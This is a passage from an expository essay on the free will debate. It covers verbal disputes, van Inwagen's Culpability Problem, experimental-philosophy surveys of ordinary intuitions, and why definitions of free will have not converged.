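It is hard to see how people could perceive an endless series of causes. When Ted asks himself why he wanted a beer, and then why he wanted that, he soon runs out of answers. This could be because the causes go on forever, because they end, or because he isn't aware of the rest. If he concluded that they have no end, he would be making the mistake Horgan describes, because he would be treating his failure to find an end as finding that there is none. Similarly, two facing mirrors can seem to show an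 endless corridor, although the reflections eventually become too dim to see.

Choice blindness is another reason for doubt. If people can invent a reason for picking a photograph they didn't pick, they can probably invent a deeper reason each time someone asks "why?". Their motives could then seem inexhaustible even if only a few affected the choice.

The suggestion also fits poorly with the earlier version of the theory. Nayakar and Srikanth match the higher levels to deeper and deeper parts of the subconscious or unconscious mind. Ted can't look inward and discover what lies in parts of his mind he isn't conscious of, let alone that there are infinitely many of them.

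## Why has no definition settled the question?

Philosophers' opinions about free will hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments in 2009 and 1,785 philosophers in 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, 2023). The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each view of free will. Its middle column covers a 2020 group comparable to the one from 2009.

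| View | 2009 | 2020, comparable group | 2020, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | 13.8% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| No free will | 12.2% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

Very few philosophers found the question too unclear to answer, but they may still have understood it differently. Frankfurt and List are both compatibilists, yet Frankfurt denies that freedom requires alternatives and List insists that it does. Conversely, someone could accept van Inwagen's definition of free will as the ability to take each of two courses of action, but disagree with him about whether anyone has it.

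### Are they using one word for several things?

The American philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's companions agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved, but argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

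Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. It matters whether the dispute about free will is verbal because, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. Suppose two of Ted's friends agree that he promised to drive his daughter home, that nobody forced him to drink, and that the distant past settled that he would drink. One says he drank of his own free will and the other denies it. With the term banned, they may find that they disagree about whether Ted deserves to suffer for what he did, in which case their dispute was real. But they may agree that it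 is fair to scold him so that he does better next time, and that nobody deserves to suffer for its own sake. Then they seem to disagree only about whether "free will" is the right name for what makes scolding fair.

Chalmers thinks some of philosophers' disputes about free will are verbal and others are substantive. The compatibilist J. J. C. Smart and the incompatibilist Derk Pereboom may differ only verbally, because they seem to agree about moral responsibility. Peter and Galen Strawson, however, disagree about moral responsibility itself.

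If the two sides have offered definitions, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with a separate numbered word for each definition. For example, freedom₁ could mean the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The two sides can then discuss whether anyone has freedom₂, whether blame requires it, and how much freedom₁ is worth. Someone may still ask which of the two is really freedom. Chalmers replies that this is a question about how people use a word, and that it would be "fetishistic" to care about the answer for its own sake once everything else was known.

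He accepts that some words matter because of what people do with them. Whether an act counts as murder or torture can change what happens to the person who did it. "Free will" may be such a word, since a court may ask whether someone signed a contract of their own free will. But a court could adopt the workable rule it needs without settling what philosophers should mean by the term.

Van Inwagen denies that compatibilists and libertarians mean different things by "free will". He argued in a 2008 essay, quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, that "free will", "compatibilist free will" and "libertarian free will" are all names for the ability to do otherwise. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* calls this "word jugglery", because the two sides have different models of how free will works. That isn't a strong objection, since two doctors can have different theories of how the same disease works.

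In a 2015 lecture, printed in the collection *Peter van Inwagen*, he took a harder line on the term. He compared "free will" to "realism", which philosophers use for at least three unrelated doctrines, and said that it means whatever a given philosopher says it means. He then tried to state the problem without using the words "free", "will", "could have" or "moral responsibility", which is a stricter version of the ban that Chalmers recommends. The result rests on two theses:

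1. On at least some occasions when people are deciding between incompatible courses of action, they are able to take each of them.
2. If people are ever to blame for the harm that their decisions cause, the first thesis is true.

There are seemingly unanswerable arguments that the first thesis conflicts with determinism, and others that it conflicts with indeterminism. If both sets are sound, the first thesis is false. If the second thesis is true, it then follows that nothing is ever anyone's fault. But in an example of van Inwagen's, Professor Lustig gives a student top marks in exchange for sex, loses his job and ruins his family, and the ruin seems obviously his fault. So either one of the arguments contains a mistake or what seems obvious is false. Van Inwagen called this the Culpability Problem and admitted that he had given up on it. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025),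 he still defends a version of the second thesis, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if, on some occasion, they were able to act otherwise.

This shows that there is a hard problem whatever we call it, but much depends on what "able" means. A pianist stranded on an island with no piano is able to play in one sense and unable in another. Van Inwagen uses promises to pick out the sense he means. Tim can properly promise Alice a lift to work only if he believes he is able to give her one, and the pianist can't properly promise to play tonight. A compatibilist can accept this and add that Ted, in a deterministic world, can properly promise to stay on the sofa, because he will stay if he decides to. Van Inwagen would answer that Ted's belief that he is able to stay may be false.

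With "able" banned too, the two sides can still ask whether Lustig would be to blame if physicists proved that determinism is true. Most compatibilists would say yes, but van Inwagen's second thesis and the consequence argument together imply that he would not. This disagreement doesn't look verbal, because it affects how people should treat Lustig.

Banning "blame", "fault" and "deserve" as well would eventually leave the two sides with no words in which to disagree. Chalmers allows for this, noting that if "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would make every moral dispute impossible to state but would not show that those disputes had been verbal. He suspects that for some philosophers moral responsibility is a basic idea in this sense, and that for others, including van Inwagen, the basic idea is what a person could have done. If he is right, confusion about words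 explains some of the disagreement about free will but not its core.

### What do people without a theory say?

Philosophers on both sides have claimed to defend the ordinary idea of free will. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues point out that ordinary opinion would be irrelevant if free will were a purely technical concept, as validity is for logicians. But most philosophers want a theory that bears on everyday beliefs about responsibility, so those beliefs are worth investigating.

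Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked undergraduates who had not studied the problem to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in 2150. It deduces from this that Jeremy Hall, who will be born twenty years later, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions, he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it existed anyway.

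Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described two universes to students in Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so if John decides to have French fries, he *had* to decide that. In Universe B, human decisions are an exception. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B. Some students then answered a general question about Universe A. Others read about Bill, who kills his wife and children in Universe A to be with his secretary.

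| Deterministic case | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | Did he act of his own free will? | 76% yes |
| Jeremy saves a child | Did he act of his own free will? | 68% yes |
| Jeremy goes jogging | Did he act of his own free will? | 79% yes |
| Jeremy robs a bank | Is he blameworthy? | 83% yes |
| Anyone in Universe A | Can a person be fully morally responsible? | 86% no |
| Bill, described in one sentence | Can he be fully morally responsible? | 50% yes |
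| Bill, described in more detail | Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% yes |

Different students answered the general question and the detailed question about Bill. But if the two groups were alike, at least 58 per cent of people (86 + 72 − 100) would say both that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible and that Bill, who lives there, is. Many would presumably notice the contradiction if asked both questions in a row, but we can't tell from these results which answer they would give up.

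Nichols and Knobe suggest that most people have an incompatibilist theory, but that a story about a murder makes them angry enough to blame the murderer anyway. That would explain why so many more students held Bill responsible. It doesn't explain why 79 per cent thought that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, since jogging gives people no reason to be angry. Perhaps thinking about a particular person is enough to make the past seem less important. The two descriptions of determinism may also matter. Students read that each decision in Bill's universe *has* to happen, whereas a computer could predict Jeremy's jog without seeming to force him to go.

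Van Inwagen's lecture suggests another explanation. He says that in everyday life people use "free will" almost only in the phrase "of his own free will", which means that nobody coerced the person. The students may have correctly reported that nobody made Jeremy go jogging. This weakens the evidence from the free will figures, but it doesn't explain why 83 per cent blamed him for the robbery.

When Nahmias and colleagues asked whether Jeremy could have chosen differently, the answers depended on what he had done. Most (67 per cent) said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62 per cent said he could not have chosen to leave the child in the fire, and 57 per cent said he could not have chosen to skip his jog. The computer's prediction was equally certain in all three stories. A majority of one group said Jeremy saved the child of his own free will, while a majority of another group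 said he could not have chosen otherwise. This fits Wolf's view of good and bad acts better than any definition that always requires alternatives, though jogging is neither good nor bad.

*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2019), a much larger survey, tested whether such answers hold outside the United States. The researchers questioned 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Some read a version of Bill's story. The others read about Martin, who kills a friend for having an affair with his wife. Scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain so that they can make him kill the friend if he decides not to, but he decides to do it on his own and they never interfere. The researchers left out anyone who misunderstood the story.

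| | Martin (chip never used) | Bill (determined by the past) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 3.31 |
| Blame, from 1 to 7 | 5.90 | 4.67 |
| Punishment, from 1 to 7 | 5.98 | 5.04 |

Most people thought Martin was free even though he could not have avoided killing his friend, so they didn't treat alternatives as essential to freedom. But more than half denied that Bill acted freely, and on average they thought he had little control, yet they still thought he deserved blame and fairly severe punishment. This is a problem for anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires, because these people seem ready to blame someone they thought largely lacked that control.

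The answers also varied by region. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, people assigned similar blame and punishment to both men, while most people in Europe, the Middle East and the Americas assigned more to Martin. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that people in Asia tend to explain behaviour by a person's circumstances and Westerners by the person's character. The stories also differed in length and in the killers' motives, so they don't test any one idea in isolation. But the results make it doubtful that people share one ordinary concept for a definition to match.

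Misunderstanding is a serious problem in these studies. Of the people who read about Bill, 31 per cent denied that earlier events had brought about his decision, although the story said that earlier events brought about everything. Among those who did understand, people who scored better on a short reasoning test were less likely to think Bill was free. But the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in their answers about his freedom, so this doesn't show that careful thought leads people to incompatibilism.

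These studies are good evidence that ordinary judgements about free will are mixed, but weaker evidence that the concept itself is inconsistent, because emotion, wording and misunderstanding could also produce conflicting answers. Either way, a philosopher who promises to capture the ordinary idea will have to reject many ordinary judgements.

### Definitions for different purposes

Chalmers recommends asking what we want free will to do, instead of what it is, and then looking for something that can do it. People want it to do several different jobs. Physicists who run Bell experiments need settings that are unrelated to the particles, and a quasar can provide them. A judge deciding whether a contract is valid needs to know whether anyone threatened the signer. Ted, wondering whether he could have stayed on the sofa, may want to know whether the state of the world in 1900 had already determined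 what he would do. An answer can fully meet one of these needs and be of no use for the other two.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas applies this approach to blame. He thinks ordinary people have an incompatibilist idea of free will, but he doesn't conclude that nobody has free will. He proposes revising the idea to fit the purpose of holding people responsible, which he thinks is to make them better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. On this view, roughly, Ted has the free will that matters if he can see that his promise to his daughter is a reason to stay sober and can act on that reason. As an alcoholic, he may lack it. The saint has it, and so does the materialist if he can recognise the beggar's hunger as a reason to give.

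Critics complain that such proposals use the name "free will" for something else. Van Inwagen makes this complaint about Dennett, who argues that we should treat free will as we treat colour. According to Dennett, science has shown that colours are very different from what most people think, but we don't conclude that nothing is coloured. Van Inwagen compares this to telling someone who is looking for the fountain of youth that it exists, but is really a programme of diet and exercise that can prolong youthful vigour by up to fifteen years.

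The joke works because the traveller wanted never to grow old, which diet and exercise can't give him. Whether it works against Vargas depends on what people wanted from free will. His revised idea may satisfy someone who wanted a fair basis for blaming Ted, but not someone who wanted Ted's action not to have been settled by the distant past. Vargas can reply that he never offered the latter, but then his success doesn't settle the question for people who were asking about the past.

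The philosopher Mark Balaguer separates the meaning of the term from the facts about human beings. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, he says that we can learn what the solar system is like without using the word "planet", by introducing new terms with clear definitions. In the same way, we can study human decisions by asking whether people have "Humean freedom", which is roughly the ability to act as they choose, or "L-freedom", the kind that libertarians believe in. How English speakers use the term "free will" determines which of these it means, but not which of them people have. Balaguer regards the latter as an open scientific problem. Whether people have L-freedom depends largely on whether, when someone is torn between two options, the brain leaves the outcome open until the moment of choice.

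This division of labour is sensible, because studying how people use a word can't show how brains work. But L-freedom requires that a decision be undetermined and also that it not be random in a way that removes control. Neuroscientists might one day establish the first. Suppose they find that nothing fixes which way the pulse in Jane's brain will go as she decides whether to confess. Van Inwagen would still ask how the pulse's path could be up to her. Balaguer would answer that Jane made the decision for her own reasons. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is enough for control, and more data about the pulse wouldn't resolve the dispute.

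### Does the concept demand something impossible?

If free will can't exist in a deterministic world or in an indeterministic one, it can't exist at all, so van Inwagen has worried that the concept may be incoherent. He thinks one of the arguments behind this worry must contain a mistake, but he can't find it. In *Origins of the Free Will Problem*, McGinn also believes the apparent inconsistency will disappear on closer examination.

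Apparent contradictions sometimes do disappear when someone finds a better definition. Seventeenth-century mathematicians calculated how fast a quantity changes by giving it a tiny increase, h. For x² at x = 3, the rate is

((3 + h)² − 9)/h = 6 + h.

They then set h to zero and got 6. But nobody can divide by zero, so h had to be nonzero at the start of the calculation and zero at the end. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley ridiculed such increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities". In the nineteenth century mathematicians removed the contradiction by defining a limit, which never requires h to be zero. The limit is 6 because, for any margin ε above zero, the result stays within ε of 6 whenever h is nonzero and closer to zero than ε.

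Chalmers uses limits as an example of a definition that brought real progress, not just new terminology. He attributes this to the jobs the concept had to do, such as explaining what continuous functions and rates of change are. Mathematicians already agreed about those jobs and knew that the right answer in this case was 6, so a definition that gave any other number would have been wrong.

The definition of computation also had the advantage that different proposals for it agreed. Before the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a calculation that someone could carry out by following fixed rules, but they had no general definition. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed one based on a formal system for defining functions, and Turing proposed another based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing showed that these very different definitions cover exactly the same functions,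 and later proposals agreed with them. The informal idea was too inexact for anyone to prove that the definitions matched it, but their agreement made it very hard to believe that they were all wrong in the same way.

Temperature became a precise idea through a similar kind of agreement. Thermometers filled with different substances gave close enough readings to show that they were measuring something in common, and physicists could then use theory to correct the differences. The definition also preserved most clear judgments, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice.

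Definitions of free will have not converged in this way. Georgiev's measure assigns no free will to a saint who is certain to give, while the model that Nayakar and Srikanth published in 2012 assigns her the maximum. Aaronson's definition covers only whether a choice is "free", not whether it is "willed", and under it she is free only because she belongs to a species that nobody can predict. There is also no equivalent of boiling water. Almost everyone agrees that a radium atom has no free will, but some physicists and mathematicians apply the term to particles, and people disagree about the saint, the willing addict and Bill.

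Disagreement among definitions doesn't prove that the concept is impossible, because people who want different things would also define it differently. To prove it impossible, someone would have to state the conditions exactly, derive a contradiction from them, and show that people would not accept anything less. The economist Kenneth Arrow did the first two for voting in 1951. He listed a few conditions that a fair way of combining voters' rankings seems to need, such as that no single voter dictates the result. He then proved that no method meets all of them when there are three or more options. At least one condition therefore has to be dropped, though people can still disagree about which.

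One version of free will contradicts itself. It requires an act to be independent of everything before it, to meet the strictest physical criterion, and also to depend on an earlier intention, so that the person has control. But few people want their acts to be independent of their own intentions. If freedom requires only that nothing outside a person's will determines the act, the contradiction disappears, and the remaining difficulty is explaining where that will comes from.

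Galen Strawson's argument that people would have to create themselves to be responsible is the most serious attempt to turn that difficulty into a proof. Its conditions are exact enough, and it comes close to deriving a contradiction, but there is no agreement that responsibility requires self-creation. Of the students asked whether Jeremy was to blame for robbing the bank, 83 per cent said he was, even though everything about him followed from the state of the world twenty years before he was born.
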